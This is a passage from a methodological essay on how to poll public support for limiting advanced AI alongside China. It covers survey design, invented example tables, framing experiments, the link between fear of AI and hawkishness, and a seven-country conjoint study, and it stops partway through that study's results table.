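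Random assignment avoids all of this because each person sees only one version. Any difference between groups comes from the wording or from chance, but chance matters more because the groups are small. With 1,000 people in five groups of 200, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 9.8 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 3,850 people in total. Random assignment also can't identify conditional restrainers, because that takes at least two answers from the same person. It shows only the net change in support, which could hide people moving in both directions.

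The best option is probably to combine the two. Everyone answers all five versions in a random order, and the pollster starts by analysing only the version each person saw first. This gives a randomised experiment in which earlier versions can't influence the answers. If the later answers show similar differences between versions, the pollster can be more confident in the patterns in each person's answers. If they don't, the order of questions has probably distorted the answers.

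### Sorting 1,000 respondents

All the numbers in this example are invented. A pollster asks 1,000 people about the alone and matched versions and gets these answers.

| | Matched: support | Matched: oppose | Matched: not sure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alone: support** | 240 | 20 | 20 | 280 |
| **Alone: oppose** | 330 | 190 | 50 | 570 |
| **Alone: not sure** | 60 | 10 | 80 | 150 |
| **Total** | 630 | 220 | 150 | 1,000 |

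The pollster sorts people as follows:

- **Unilateral restrainers (240)** support both versions.
- **Conditional restrainers (330)** oppose acting alone but support matching China.
- **Racers (190)** oppose both versions.
- **Undecided (240)** are everyone else, including the 20 people who support acting alone but oppose matching China.

A single question about matching China would have shown 63% support, but not which groups it came from. Conditional restrainers are the largest group and outnumber unilateral restrainers by almost three to two, but neither group is a majority without the other. Two separate polls, one on each version, would have given a difference of 35 points (63% − 28%). That is close to the true 33% only because people in the undecided group happen to nearly cancel out.

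The answers of the 20 people who support acting alone but oppose matching China are hard to explain, but they help the pollster estimate how many respondents were guessing. Some of the 20 may object to coordinating anything with China, while others were probably guessing. People who choose "support" or "oppose" at random on both questions will split about equally among the four combinations of answers. So if all 20 were guessing, about 20 of the 330 apparent conditional restrainers probably were too. If 150 people had supported acting alone but opposed matching China, the whole classification would be suspect.

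The label "racer" also needs checking. Some of the 190 may want the United States to beat China, while others may think AI is harmless or dislike government limits on business. A follow-up question on whether the government should speed up AI development would help separate them. Someone who opposes limits and doesn't care who wins isn't a racer, and evidence about China's behaviour is unlikely to change their mind.

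### Distrust of China, and whether verification helps

The main objection to mutual restraint is that China would cheat. In an older poll by the America's New Majority Project, 74% of Americans didn't trust China's Communist Party to comply with agreements limiting AI. More recent polls on China in general suggest many people would still be suspicious. In November 2026, 28% called China an enemy and another 32% called it unfriendly, according to YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026).

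Many of the same people may still want better relations. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found in 2026 that more than half of Americans favoured cooperation and engagement with China, including a growing number of Republicans. In YouGov's May survey, *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), 35% wanted a closer relationship and 15% a more distant one.

AI looks like a harder case than most. In the May survey, 39% thought American companies should share medical research with Chinese companies, but only 10% thought they should share AI research, with 53% against and 36% unsure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that only 5% expected AI to have a positive effect on relations between the two countries. None of this shows that Americans would reject mutual limits. Sharing research helps China build AI, while a treaty would restrict what it builds, so a hawk could consistently oppose sharing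 and support a treaty.

Whether distrust leads someone to reject a treaty depends on what they think is at stake. Suppose a person compares a treaty with continuing to race. Let G be the benefit they see in both countries holding back, L the harm if the United States holds back while China cheats, and q the chance that China complies. The treaty looks better than racing when

qG > (1 − q)L, or q > L / (G + L)

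If being cheated is three times as bad as mutual restraint is good, a person needs to be more than 75% sure that China will comply to favor restraint. Inspections may deter cheating, which makes compliance more likely, and may catch it early, which reduces the harm. If early detection made the harm only as large as the benefit, being more than 50% sure would be enough. Pollsters should ask people how likely they think China is to comply, from 0 to 100, with and without inspections. A person who supports a verified treaty but still expects China to cheat may be relying on early detection, or may not have thought much about it.

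Continuing the invented example, the same 1,000 people might support the five versions in these numbers.

| Version | Unilateral (240) | Conditional (330) | Racers (190) | Undecided (240) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 240 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 280 |
| Matched | 240 | 330 | 0 | 60 | 630 |
| Treaty | 235 | 220 | 5 | 60 | 520 |
| Verified treaty | 235 | 285 | 10 | 60 | 590 |
| Suspected cheating | 215 | 100 | 0 | 45 | 360 |

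Support falls by 110 people when respondents no longer have a guarantee that China has stopped, and adding inspections recovers a net 70, about two-thirds of the loss. Nearly all the people who change their answers are conditional restrainers. A suspicion of cheating then lowers support by another 230, and the treaty loses its majority. A government with these results would have a good chance of winning public support for a verified treaty, but a much worse chance of keeping that support through a crisis.

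Asking everyone about every version also reduces the margin of error. If 100 of 1,000 respondents switched to supporting the treaty because of inspections and 30 switched away, the margin of error on the 7-point gain would be about 2.2 points. If the pollster instead split respondents into five random groups of 200, one for each version, the margin would be about 9.7 points, too large to tell whether inspections had raised support at all.

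A real survey would have to test verification more thoroughly than this, because "verified" is a reassuring word and few respondents know whether inspectors could find a hidden AI project. It could tell some respondents that inspections would have a 90% chance of catching a violation within a year, and tell others 50%. If both groups support the treaty equally, they are probably reacting to the mention of inspections and not to how well the inspections would work. That support could disappear once opponents pointed out gaps in the inspections.

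The question also has to say that inspectors would visit American data centres as well as Chinese ones. People who don't want companies to share AI research with China may not want foreign inspectors near it either. A pollster who describes only inspections in China will make verification look more popular than it is. Half the sample could read a version that spells out the visits to American sites, and the difference between the halves would show how much mentioning those visits reduces support.

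If a treaty with inspections that are likely to succeed gets barely more support than an unverified one, then the lack of checks isn't why people oppose it. They may not want an agreement with China, in which case better inspection technology wouldn't change their minds.

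## Testing how shared-danger and race messages change answers

A survey experiment can show how much mentioning China changes people's answers, because only the message varies. Existing polls differ in too many other ways for comparisons between them to show this. In the one experiment found so far that tested race and shared-danger messages side by side, the messages changed Americans' answers by about six points at most. Answers shift by about 15 points in polls that repeat a question after mentioning a foreign rival, but part of that shift may not be due to persuasion.

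### How a framing experiment works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether talk of an AI race makes Americans less willing to limit AI. The researcher randomly assigns each respondent to one of three groups. One group reads that China may overtake the United States in AI. Another reads that AI could escape human control in either country. The control group reads nothing, or a neutral text of the same length. Everyone then answers the same question, such as whether the United States should limit its most powerful AI systems.

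With enough people, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, party and everything else, including traits that the researcher never thought to measure. The effect of a message is then a simple subtraction:

effect = support for limits after the message − support for limits in the control group

If 60% of the control group and 54% of the race group support limits, the race message has an estimated effect of −6 points. Without a control group, the researcher could still find a gap between the race group and the danger group, but couldn't tell which message had caused it. (A conjoint experiment, such as the one that *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes in seven countries, instead varies several features of a policy at once.)

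### The 2018 arms-race experiment

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested both kinds of message in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans for the Centre for the Governance of AI. The centre's report on the survey, GovAI (2019), is now dated because few people at the time had used a chatbot like ChatGPT or heard much about advanced AI.

Everyone, including the control group, first read that analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions. The control group read nothing more. GovAI's *Appendix B* gives the messages that the other three groups read:

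- **Race:** Some military and technology leaders want the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo from a National Security Council official compares China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- **War risk:** Both countries may rush to deploy military AI that they can't fully understand or control, which could lead to catastrophic accidents involving nuclear weapons. Elon Musk warns that the competition is the most likely cause of a third world war.
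- **Common humanity:** The same warning about accidents, but with a quote from Stephen Hawking instead of Musk. Hawking fears that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but thinks that good management could make it benefit the world.

Respondents then rated two statements, in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep from falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

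| Group | More military AI: agree | More military AI: disagree | Cooperate with China: agree | Cooperate with China: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (510 people) | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Race (505) | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risk (493) | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity (492) | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only the war-risk message had a clear effect, and only on answers about military investment. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports the effect as a 27% decrease in agreement. This is presumably a relative fall in the average score, not a fall of 27 percentage points, since the share who agreed fell by just 3 points and the share who disagreed rose by 6. On the survey's scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the average among people who gave an opinion fell from about 0.62 to 0.43, or roughly 30%.

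Even this effect may be due to chance. Testing three messages on two statements makes six comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. A common correction divides the 5% by six, so a result counts only if chance would produce one that large less than 0.8% of the time. A rough calculation from the published answers gives about 1.6% for the war-risk effect, which is above the 0.8% cutoff. GovAI's *Appendix C* applies the same correction to other parts of the survey.

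The results for the common-humanity group add to the doubt. This group read the same paragraph about accidents as the war-risk group, yet its support for military investment nearly matched the control group's. Either the choice of quote mattered a great deal or the war-risk result was partly due to chance.

The race message had no clear effect on either statement, but the control group had also just read about an arms race. The experiment therefore shows only how the race message affects people who are already thinking about an arms race. A control group that had read nothing about China would have been more informative.

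Zhang and Dafoe concluded that people who want to warn the public about an arms race need to explain the policy trade-offs. Their main evidence was that respondents didn't treat military investment and cooperation as alternatives. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so one barely predicted the other. In the war-risk group it was −0.12, which suggests those respondents saw slightly more conflict between the two. The advice is sensible but untested, because none of the messages told people that military investment could make cooperation less likely. Respondents who agreed with both statements weren't necessarily confused. A government can arm and negotiate at the same time, and a hawk may think that arming will persuade China to negotiate.

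### Asking the same people twice

In June 2024, America's New Majority Project (2024) asked people which AI policies they preferred, and 66% chose limits on rapid development while 19% chose letting Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. It then told them that slowing down could make China the world leader in AI and asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety. 43% chose Chinese leadership and 36% chose rapid development at home. When it asked about policy again, support for limits had fallen to 50% and support for speed had risen to 33%.

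The 16-point drop is weaker evidence than the GovAI experiment's results, though it is much larger than any of them. Nobody answered the policy question twice without reading about China in between, so we can't tell how many people would have changed their answers anyway. Some people will take the warning about China as a hint about the answer the pollster expects, and others will stick to their first answer to look consistent, so the true effect could be smaller or larger than 16 points.

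A control group would help. A random half of the sample could answer the policy question, then an unrelated question, then the policy question again. If support for limits fell by 16 points in the China half and by 5 points in the control half, the estimated effect of raising China would be 11 points. But only the China half would get the hint about what the pollster expects. Asking the policy question just once, before the China question for half the sample and after it for the rest, would make that hint weaker.

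Gallup found a similar jump in support for AI weapons. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39% of Americans supported and 48% opposed the US developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons. If other nations developed them first, 53% supported it and 32% opposed it. The survey covered 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

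The second question describes a different situation, so this shift isn't really a framing effect. A person can consistently want the United States to hold back unless others go ahead. Opposition fell from 48% to 32%, so at least a third of opponents dropped their opposition once other nations had gone ahead. This is among the closest that American polling comes to measuring conditional restraint, although it concerns weapons and Gallup asked about other nations in general, despite Axios' headline.

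### What later experiments add

*AI on the Battlefield?* reports an experiment on autonomous weapons within a survey of 2,500 Americans. People who learned that rivals or allies were already developing such weapons became more supportive of them. But competition from other countries didn't change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. A race message may make people want their own side to build more without turning them against an agreement that limits every country.

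The paper attributes the higher support for weapons to concern about security. That is probably part of the reason, but news about allies also had an effect, and allies aren't a threat. Some respondents may have found the weapons more acceptable once they knew friendly governments were building them. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, also give some reason to doubt that the enemy matters much. In their experiment in four countries, including the United States and China, telling people that the opponent was an aggressive state rather than a terrorist group had no significant effect on support for using autonomous weapons.

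Longer texts about AI in general can have clearer effects. For a study published in *Science Communication* in 2025, researchers gave Americans mock news articles in May 2024 on either the benefits or the risks of AI. The articles were just over 400 words long and covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. On a seven-point scale, the article on risks lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points compared with a control group that read only a definition of AI, while the article on benefits raised support by 0.24 points. The article on risks also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the article on benefits had no clear effect on it.

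The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so it kept some impatient people of the kind removed from the other groups, and the groups may have become less alike. The control group ended up with 1,330 people, compared with 829 who read about benefits and 877 who read about risks. This could have distorted the estimates somewhat, though it probably can't explain the risks article's whole effect. A more basic limit is that the articles weren't about China or a race, so they can't show whether people would still fear AI after reading an argument about falling behind.

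The warnings about AI that are most likely to mobilise people may be the least useful for building support for a treaty. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. But domestic rules can give people who worry about jobs or children most of what they want. The danger of losing control of AI gives people a much stronger reason to care what China builds.

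### From the survey to a real debate

Many Americans have already heard the race message. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the advertisement as part of a case Silicon Valley leaders have made for years.

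Suppose a race message persuades 10% of people the first time they hear it and nobody after that. If 70% of a sample have already heard it, an experiment will show an effect of 3 points (10% × 30%), even though the message has already changed the minds of another 7%. A small effect could mean that race messages don't work or that they have already worked. Random assignment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it spreads people who have already heard the message equally across the groups.

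Participants in randomised experiments, too, may give the answers they think the researcher wants. Someone who reads about an AI catastrophe and is then asked about limiting AI can tell which answer is expected. To check for this, a researcher can tell a random part of the sample what result she expects. If that group's answers look like everyone else's, such guesses probably aren't producing the effect.

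Effects can also fade, or never appear outside a survey. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single chatbot conversation during a survey moved people's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations towards the side they had disagreed with, which would take someone from the median to about the 64th percentile of opinion. Covert persuasion during eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use had very little effect. People in the survey knew what they were discussing and had to pay attention, so fading alone may not explain the difference. Voters mostly meet arguments about AI in passing, so their experience is closer to the eight weeks of chatbot use than to the survey. To measure fading itself, researchers have to ask the outcome question again weeks later, without repeating the message.

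Most experiments also show each person only one side. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found that support for autonomous weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary (*Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, Duck of Minerva, 2016). In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Charli Carpenter called this result unsurprising and denied that it supported Horowitz's wider conclusion about how far the public opposes such weapons. I think Carpenter is right about the limits of the evidence. The experiment shows that opinion can change, but not what people would think after hearing the other side.

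Adding a fourth group that reads both messages would test this. Suppose support for limits is 60% with no message, 52% after the race message and 66% after the danger message. If the effects add up, support among people who read both should be 58% (60 − 8 + 6). A result of 53% would mean that the danger message has much less effect on people who also read the race message. The order of the messages should be random, since the one people read last may influence them more.

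Some polls come close to testing this by including the opposing argument in the question. Swartz describes a Change Research poll that asked people to weigh stricter rules against America's lead. But unless a randomly chosen group answers the same question without any mention of China, we can't tell how much the argument reduced support.

The survey also has to offer every group the same alternatives. As with its question on banning more powerful AI, the AI Policy Institute found that support for banning local data centres depended on the alternative, falling from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safeguards. This drop was larger than the one in the New Majority poll.

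### How many people an experiment needs

Small experiments often miss real effects. To detect a difference between two groups, a researcher needs about this many people in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who support limits in the two groups, and d is the difference between them. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, which means that it will detect a real difference of size d four times out of five. When support is near 50%, the part in square brackets is about 0.5. For a difference of five points, that gives

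n = 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 1,570

or 3,140 people in total. The design with four groups would need about 6,280.

The GovAI groups had about 500 people each. Comparing percentages between groups of that size gives only about a 35% chance of detecting a five-point effect, and the chance reaches 80% only for effects of about nine points. Average scores are a bit more sensitive, but the experiment could still easily have missed a modest effect on support for cooperation, so its results rule out only large effects of those messages.

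Detecting a five-point difference between Republicans and Democrats in the effect of a race message takes four times as many people as detecting a five-point effect overall. The researcher has to estimate the effect in each party and subtract one from the other. Each estimate uses half the sample, which doubles its variance (the square of its typical error), and the subtraction doubles the variance again. The table assumes equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and leaves out independents, who would increase the number of people needed.

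| What the researcher wants to detect | Groups | People in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall effect of 10 points | 2 | 390 | 780 |
| Overall effect of 5 points | 2 | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| Party difference of 5 points | 4 | 3,140 | 12,560 |
| Party difference of 2.5 points | 4 | 12,560 | 50,240 |

The last row may be the most realistic. If a message lowers support for limits by 6.25 points among Republicans and 3.75 points among Democrats, the average effect is 5 points, but the effects differ between the parties by only 2.5 points. Also asking the policy question at the start can reduce the sample needed. If people's first and second answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first answer roughly halves the required sample, but asking twice makes the purpose of the study easier to guess.

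Researchers with smaller samples sometimes mistakenly report that a message "worked" on Republicans but not on Democrats because only the Republican result was statistically significant. If the effect is 6 points among Republicans and 3 points among Democrats, each with a margin of error of 4 points, the difference between them is 3 points with a margin of error of about 5.7, so the parties may well have reacted in the same way. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* reports a large experiment on the threat from China in which the foreign policy preferences of Democrats and Republicans shifted in parallel, whoever delivered the message.

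## Checking whether people who fear AI catastrophe are more or less hawkish on China

No survey found so far reports whether Americans who fear an AI catastrophe are more or less hawkish on China than other Americans. In the closest two, RAND asked the same people about monitoring advanced AI and about Chinese leadership in AI, and a nine-country study measured both fear of AI and attitudes to military force. The nine-country figures make a very strong link unlikely, but neither survey shows whether the link is positive or negative.

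### Two opposed predictions

Fear of AI could make people want a deal with China. If nobody can control advanced AI, winning the race protects no one, and stopping American development achieves little while Chinese laboratories continue. People with this fear need China to stop too, which could make even those who dislike the Chinese government more willing to compromise with it.

Fear of AI could also make people want their own country to control the technology first. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is inevitable, and who trusts American developers to be more careful than Chinese ones, has a good reason to want America to lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a common view in Washington that regulation mustn't slow American companies because the country can't afford to lose the race. It finds similar reasoning among Chinese leaders, who treat AI as a contest for national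 survival. But this is mostly a fear of losing the race. Someone who fears AI itself would reach the same conclusion only if they also held another belief, such as that China would break any deal.

By the earlier rule, a treaty looks better than racing when the chance that China complies is above L / (G + L). Fear of losing control of AI mainly raises G, the benefit of both countries holding back, because racing itself looks more dangerous. In the earlier example, doubling G lowers the required chance from 75% to 60%. Fear of what China would do with AI mainly raises L, the harm if China cheats, and doubling L instead raises the required chance from 75% to 86%. Two people who are equally afraid of AI could therefore want opposite policies because they fear different things.

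### Measuring hawkishness

Researchers measure hawkishness with questions about force, compromise and the rival itself. *Beyond Killer Robots*, the nine-country study, asked how far people agreed with four statements:

- War is sometimes necessary to protect one's own country's interests.
- The respondent's country needs a strong military to achieve anything in international politics.
- It should do everything in its power, including using force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states.
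- Military force is never justified (agreement counts as dovish).

None of these questions mentions China. The best source for questions that do is the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025), which reports a July 2025 survey of 2,148 adults. Respondents chose between friendly cooperation with China and limiting the growth of its power, and said whether they saw China's rise as a critical threat. In a separate October survey, Americans gave China an average of 35 on a scale from 0 (very negative feelings) to 100 (very positive).

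Small changes in wording can matter a lot. In March 2026, YouGov asked half of 1,107 adult citizens whether they were more of a "hawk", someone who thinks the US should use force frequently, or a "dove", someone who thinks it should do so rarely or never. The other half got the same descriptions without the labels.

| Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use force frequently, no label (YouGov) | 14% | 5% | 21% |
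| Use force frequently, labelled "hawk" (YouGov) | 20% | 6% | 44% |
| Prefer cooperation and engagement with China (Chicago Council) | 53% | 66% | 33% |
| Working with China on common concerns is very important (Chicago Council) | 43% | 66% | 23% |
| China's rise is a critical threat (Chicago Council) | 50% | 44% | 66% |

Using the word "hawk" widened the gap between the parties from 16 points to 38. If Democrats are also more afraid of AI, a pollster who used the word would find a stronger link between fear and dovishness than one who described the same views in plain language.

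Supporting the use of force is also different from being tough on China. Few Americans want to use force frequently, but 44% want to limit China's power. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* reports that only 29% see China's military power as a greater threat than its economic power. Some Americans want to engage with China without sharing sensitive technology. In the 2025 survey, 68% supported banning American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China, so at least 21% wanted both the ban and friendly cooperation.

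Once a survey has both measures, the simplest summary is their correlation, which runs from −1 (the most fearful people are the most dovish) to 1 (they are the most hawkish). Noisy questions push it towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of fear × reliability of hawkishness)

Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how consistently people answer the questions in a scale. Among Americans in *Beyond Killer Robots*, it was 0.81 for the fear questions and 0.69 for the hawkishness questions. At those levels, a true correlation of −0.30 between fear and hawkishness would show up as −0.22. Using single questions instead of scales would probably bring it even closer to zero.

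### The RAND survey

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports more answers from the 2025 survey on trust in institutions. Respondents answered on a scale from 0 to 10. When asked how important American leadership in AI is, 37% answered 10 and 72% answered 6 or higher. When asked how concerned they would be if China led, the figures were 38% and 72%.

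The two questions still measure different things. Sargent and colleagues report a correlation of 0.56 between them, so answers to one account for only about 31% of the variation in answers to the other (0.56²).

RAND also compared people who were more and less familiar with AI applications such as ChatGPT, holding sex, education and age constant. The more familiar people were, the more they valued American leadership, but familiarity had no clear relationship with concern about China. RAND concludes that many people want American leadership because they see AI as an opportunity, while concern about China comes from broader attitudes to the country.

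That is plausible, but some people know a lot about AI because it worries them, and they may want America to lead because they expect it to be more careful. RAND's conclusion about China also rests on finding no relationship between concern and familiarity, which doesn't show what drives the concern. Asking people how they feel about China in general and how much they expect to gain from AI would have tested both explanations directly. The analysis also didn't control for party.

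The survey had no question about catastrophe. The closest was one on monitoring the most capable AI systems for safety, which 78% rated at 6 or higher. Since 72% gave a high rating to concern about China, at least half of Americans (78% + 72% − 100%) must have rated both highly. The share would be 56% if the two attitudes were unrelated, and it could be as high as 72%.

Sargent and colleagues' regression doesn't show whether supporters of AI monitoring worry more or less about China than other people do. It shows only that support for monitoring was most clearly associated with choosing a multinational partnership, and concern about China with choosing the US government. The researchers could check how the two attitudes are related in minutes using their existing data, but wanting AI monitored is a weak proxy for fearing catastrophe, because someone who expects AI to go well may still want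 inspections.

### The nine-country study

*Beyond Killer Robots* includes a question much closer to catastrophe. Between January and March 2026, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people from online panels in each country studied, including the United States and China. On a scale from 1 to 7, Americans gave an average of 5.6 to the statement that unchecked AI could pose existential threats, higher than for the other three AI risks. They averaged 4.9 on the hawkishness scale and 2.9 on trusting China to behave responsibly.

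The researchers wanted to explain support for six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. Each extra point of perceived AI risk was associated with 0.10 points more support, although the researchers had predicted that people who saw more risk would be less supportive. Each extra point of hawkishness was associated with 0.17 points more support, and each extra point of perceived benefit with 0.45 points more.

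This result is the best evidence for the prediction that fear makes people want their own country to have the technology. The analysis held hawkishness constant, so the result can't simply mean that fearful people are hawks. The paper suggests that some respondents expect rivals to build military AI and think their own country can't do without it. It also offers a more mundane explanation. People who see large risks may just think AI is powerful, and therefore useful to an army. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

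The fear score also covers more than catastrophe. It averages the existential question with questions on unemployment, voter manipulation and losing control over our lives as AI makes more decisions, so someone worried only about jobs could score fairly high. Rerunning the analysis with the existential question alone would be an easy improvement.

Views of China and of international rules did not clearly fit either prediction. Trust in China had no clear relationship with support for military AI in any of the nine countries. People with more confidence in international rules supported military AI more (0.10 per point), although the researchers had expected them to support it less. Many people evidently don't see a strong military and international cooperation as alternatives, as Zhang and Dafoe also found in 2018.

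The paper doesn't report how fear and hawkishness relate to each other, but one of its technical checks limits the answer. It gives a variance inflation factor of 1.18 for perceived AI risk, which measures how well the other predictors, including hawkishness, jointly predict it:

1.18 = 1 / (1 − R²), so R² ≈ 0.15

All the other predictors together account for about 15% of the variation in fear. Hawkishness can't account for more than that by itself, so its correlation with fear should lie between about −0.39 and 0.39 (√0.15 ≈ 0.39). This limit applies to the nine countries together, and the United States could differ. A correlation in that range could still be strong enough to matter politically, in either direction.

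### How party can create a link

Neither survey's analysis controlled for party, which could link fear of AI to dovishness on China even if neither affects the other. AP-NORC and Pew Research Center (2026) found that Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say AI is moving too fast, while Republicans care more about competing with China.

In an invented sample of 1,000 respondents, half are Democrats and half are Republicans. Among the Democrats, 60% fear an AI catastrophe and 30% are hawkish on China, compared with 40% and 70% of the Republicans.

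| | Hawkish among the fearful | Hawkish among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 90 of 300 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Republicans | 140 of 200 (70%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |
| Everyone | 230 of 500 (46%) | 270 of 500 (54%) |

Overall, people who fear an AI catastrophe are 8 points less hawkish on China than people who don't. Within each party, the two groups are equally hawkish. The overall gap appears only because most of the fearful are Democrats and most of the others are Republicans. A campaign that made more Republicans fear AI wouldn't make them less hawkish on China.

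For two parties of equal size, the gap that party creates by itself is

gap = (party gap in fear × party gap in hawkishness) / [4 × f × (1 − f)]

where f is the share of everyone who is fearful. AP-NORC's 22-point party gap on whether AI is moving too fast and the Chicago Council's 33-point gap on engagement with China would also give about 8 points. But thinking AI is moving too fast isn't the same as fearing catastrophe. The parties gave keeping AI under human control similar importance, and if they fear catastrophe equally too, party can't explain any link.

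Party can also hide a link between fear and hawkishness. If fearful people in the example were 8 points more hawkish than others within each party, the overall gap would almost disappear, and a pollster who looked only at that gap would wrongly conclude that fear didn't matter.

The effect of party can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to AI. Democratic support for engagement with China rose by 19 points between 2024 and 2025, which the Chicago Council partly attributes to dislike of President Trump's version of competition. Fox News (2026) found independents slightly more negative about AI than Democrats (64% against 61%), but on engagement with China, independents fall between Democrats and Republicans.

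Researchers should compare people who do and don't fear AI catastrophe within each party, and account for age and sex. A sense of national strength may also matter. *Hawks Become Us* argues, using surveys in the United States, China and Russia, that people become more hawkish when they feel their country is stronger than its rival. People who think America is comfortably ahead in AI might be both more hawkish and less worried about the technology.

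### Fear of AI and fear of Chinese AI

General questions about AI risk don't separate people who fear all advanced AI from those who fear only China's. A 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project instead asked which was the greater risk to safety, Chinese leadership in AI or rapid American development. Among Republicans, 47% chose Chinese leadership, compared with 37% of Democrats and only 23% of Gen Z voters. The answers don't show how many people feared both.

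Combining fear of losing control of AI with fear of Chinese AI can give the wrong answer about hawkishness. Suppose the first fear correlates with hawkishness at −0.2, the second correlates with it at 0.4, and the two fears correlate with each other at 0.3. Their equally weighted average will correlate with hawkishness at about 0.12. The pollster would report that people who fear AI are slightly more hawkish, although people who fear losing control of it are less so. The same mixing could help explain the surprising result on military AI in the nine-country study.

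Surveys should ask people to rate three dangers separately: losing control of American AI, losing control of Chinese AI, and the Chinese government deliberately using AI against the United States. Someone who worries only about Chinese AI is closer to the rivalry view, however frightened they are.

### The missing cross-tabulation

Researchers could settle the question by checking, within each party, whether people who fear losing control of American-built AI are more or less likely than others to favor limiting China's power over engaging with it. Some of the data already exist. Before 2025, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked about the rise of China and, in the same survey, about threats to all of humanity, including AI. But respondents had to weigh AI against nuclear war and pandemics, so the question would miss many who feared AI.

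The American data from the nine-country study are more promising. Almost 900 Americans answered the existential question, enough to estimate the correlation between their answers and their trust in China to within about 0.07. Reliable comparisons within parties would need a larger survey. Detecting an 8-point difference in hawkishness between fearful and unfearful people among both Democrats and Republicans would require about 610 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 2,450 in total.

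The survey should also ask about an AI agreement, because hawks may want one. ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), a survey of 750 Republican voters for an advocacy group, found that 77% would support President Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China and 9% would oppose it. Naming Trump probably raised support among his own party. But a year earlier, 63% of Republicans told the Chicago Council that they preferred to limit China's power. If both figures describe the same voters, at least 40% of Republicans want to limit China's power and also support negotiating with it over AI.

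## Polling in China and other countries

An AI agreement would also have to be acceptable in China. Chinese leaders would find it harder to defend a deal that their public saw as a surrender to the United States, even though they don't face competitive elections.

In the best direct comparison, Americans clearly preferred AI rules aimed at safety to rules aimed at innovation. Chinese respondents chose the two almost equally often, and leaned towards national over international rules. In other surveys, most Chinese adults see the United States as a threat but also see common interests with it. No survey found so far asks Chinese people whether their country should limit advanced AI if the United States does the same.

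### How the seven-country experiment worked

In December 2025 the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment on 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two proposals whose features the researchers vary at random. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* gives this pair as an example:

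| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The regulation would strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| Its authors would be | government authorities | technology firms |
| It would regulate AI at the | national level | international level |

Someone who picks Proposal 1 may care about safety, trust governments or like national rules, and we can't tell which from one answer. But each person judged nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and the features changed from pair to pair. Across all the pairs, safety appeared as often with governments as with firms, and as often with national rules as with international ones. So if people chose safety proposals more often than innovation proposals, the other features can't be the reason.

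The effect of a feature is the difference between how often people chose proposals with it and proposals without it. For safety over innovation, the effect was 12.5 percentage points. This makes the preference look weaker than it was, because in three-sevenths of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose, and purpose couldn't affect the choice. When the two purposes differed,

share choosing the safety proposal = 50% + 7/8 × effect

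which gives about 61%.

Forcing a choice also avoids a common problem in comparing countries, which is that people in different countries can use rating scales differently. When people rated each proposal from 1 to 7, Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than respondents in the other countries did. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this to different habits in using the scale.

### Safety, innovation and who makes the rules

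The table gives the effects in percentage points. A negative number means people preferred the opposite, and an asterisk marks effects that could easily be due to chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments over technology firms | International over national rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
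| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
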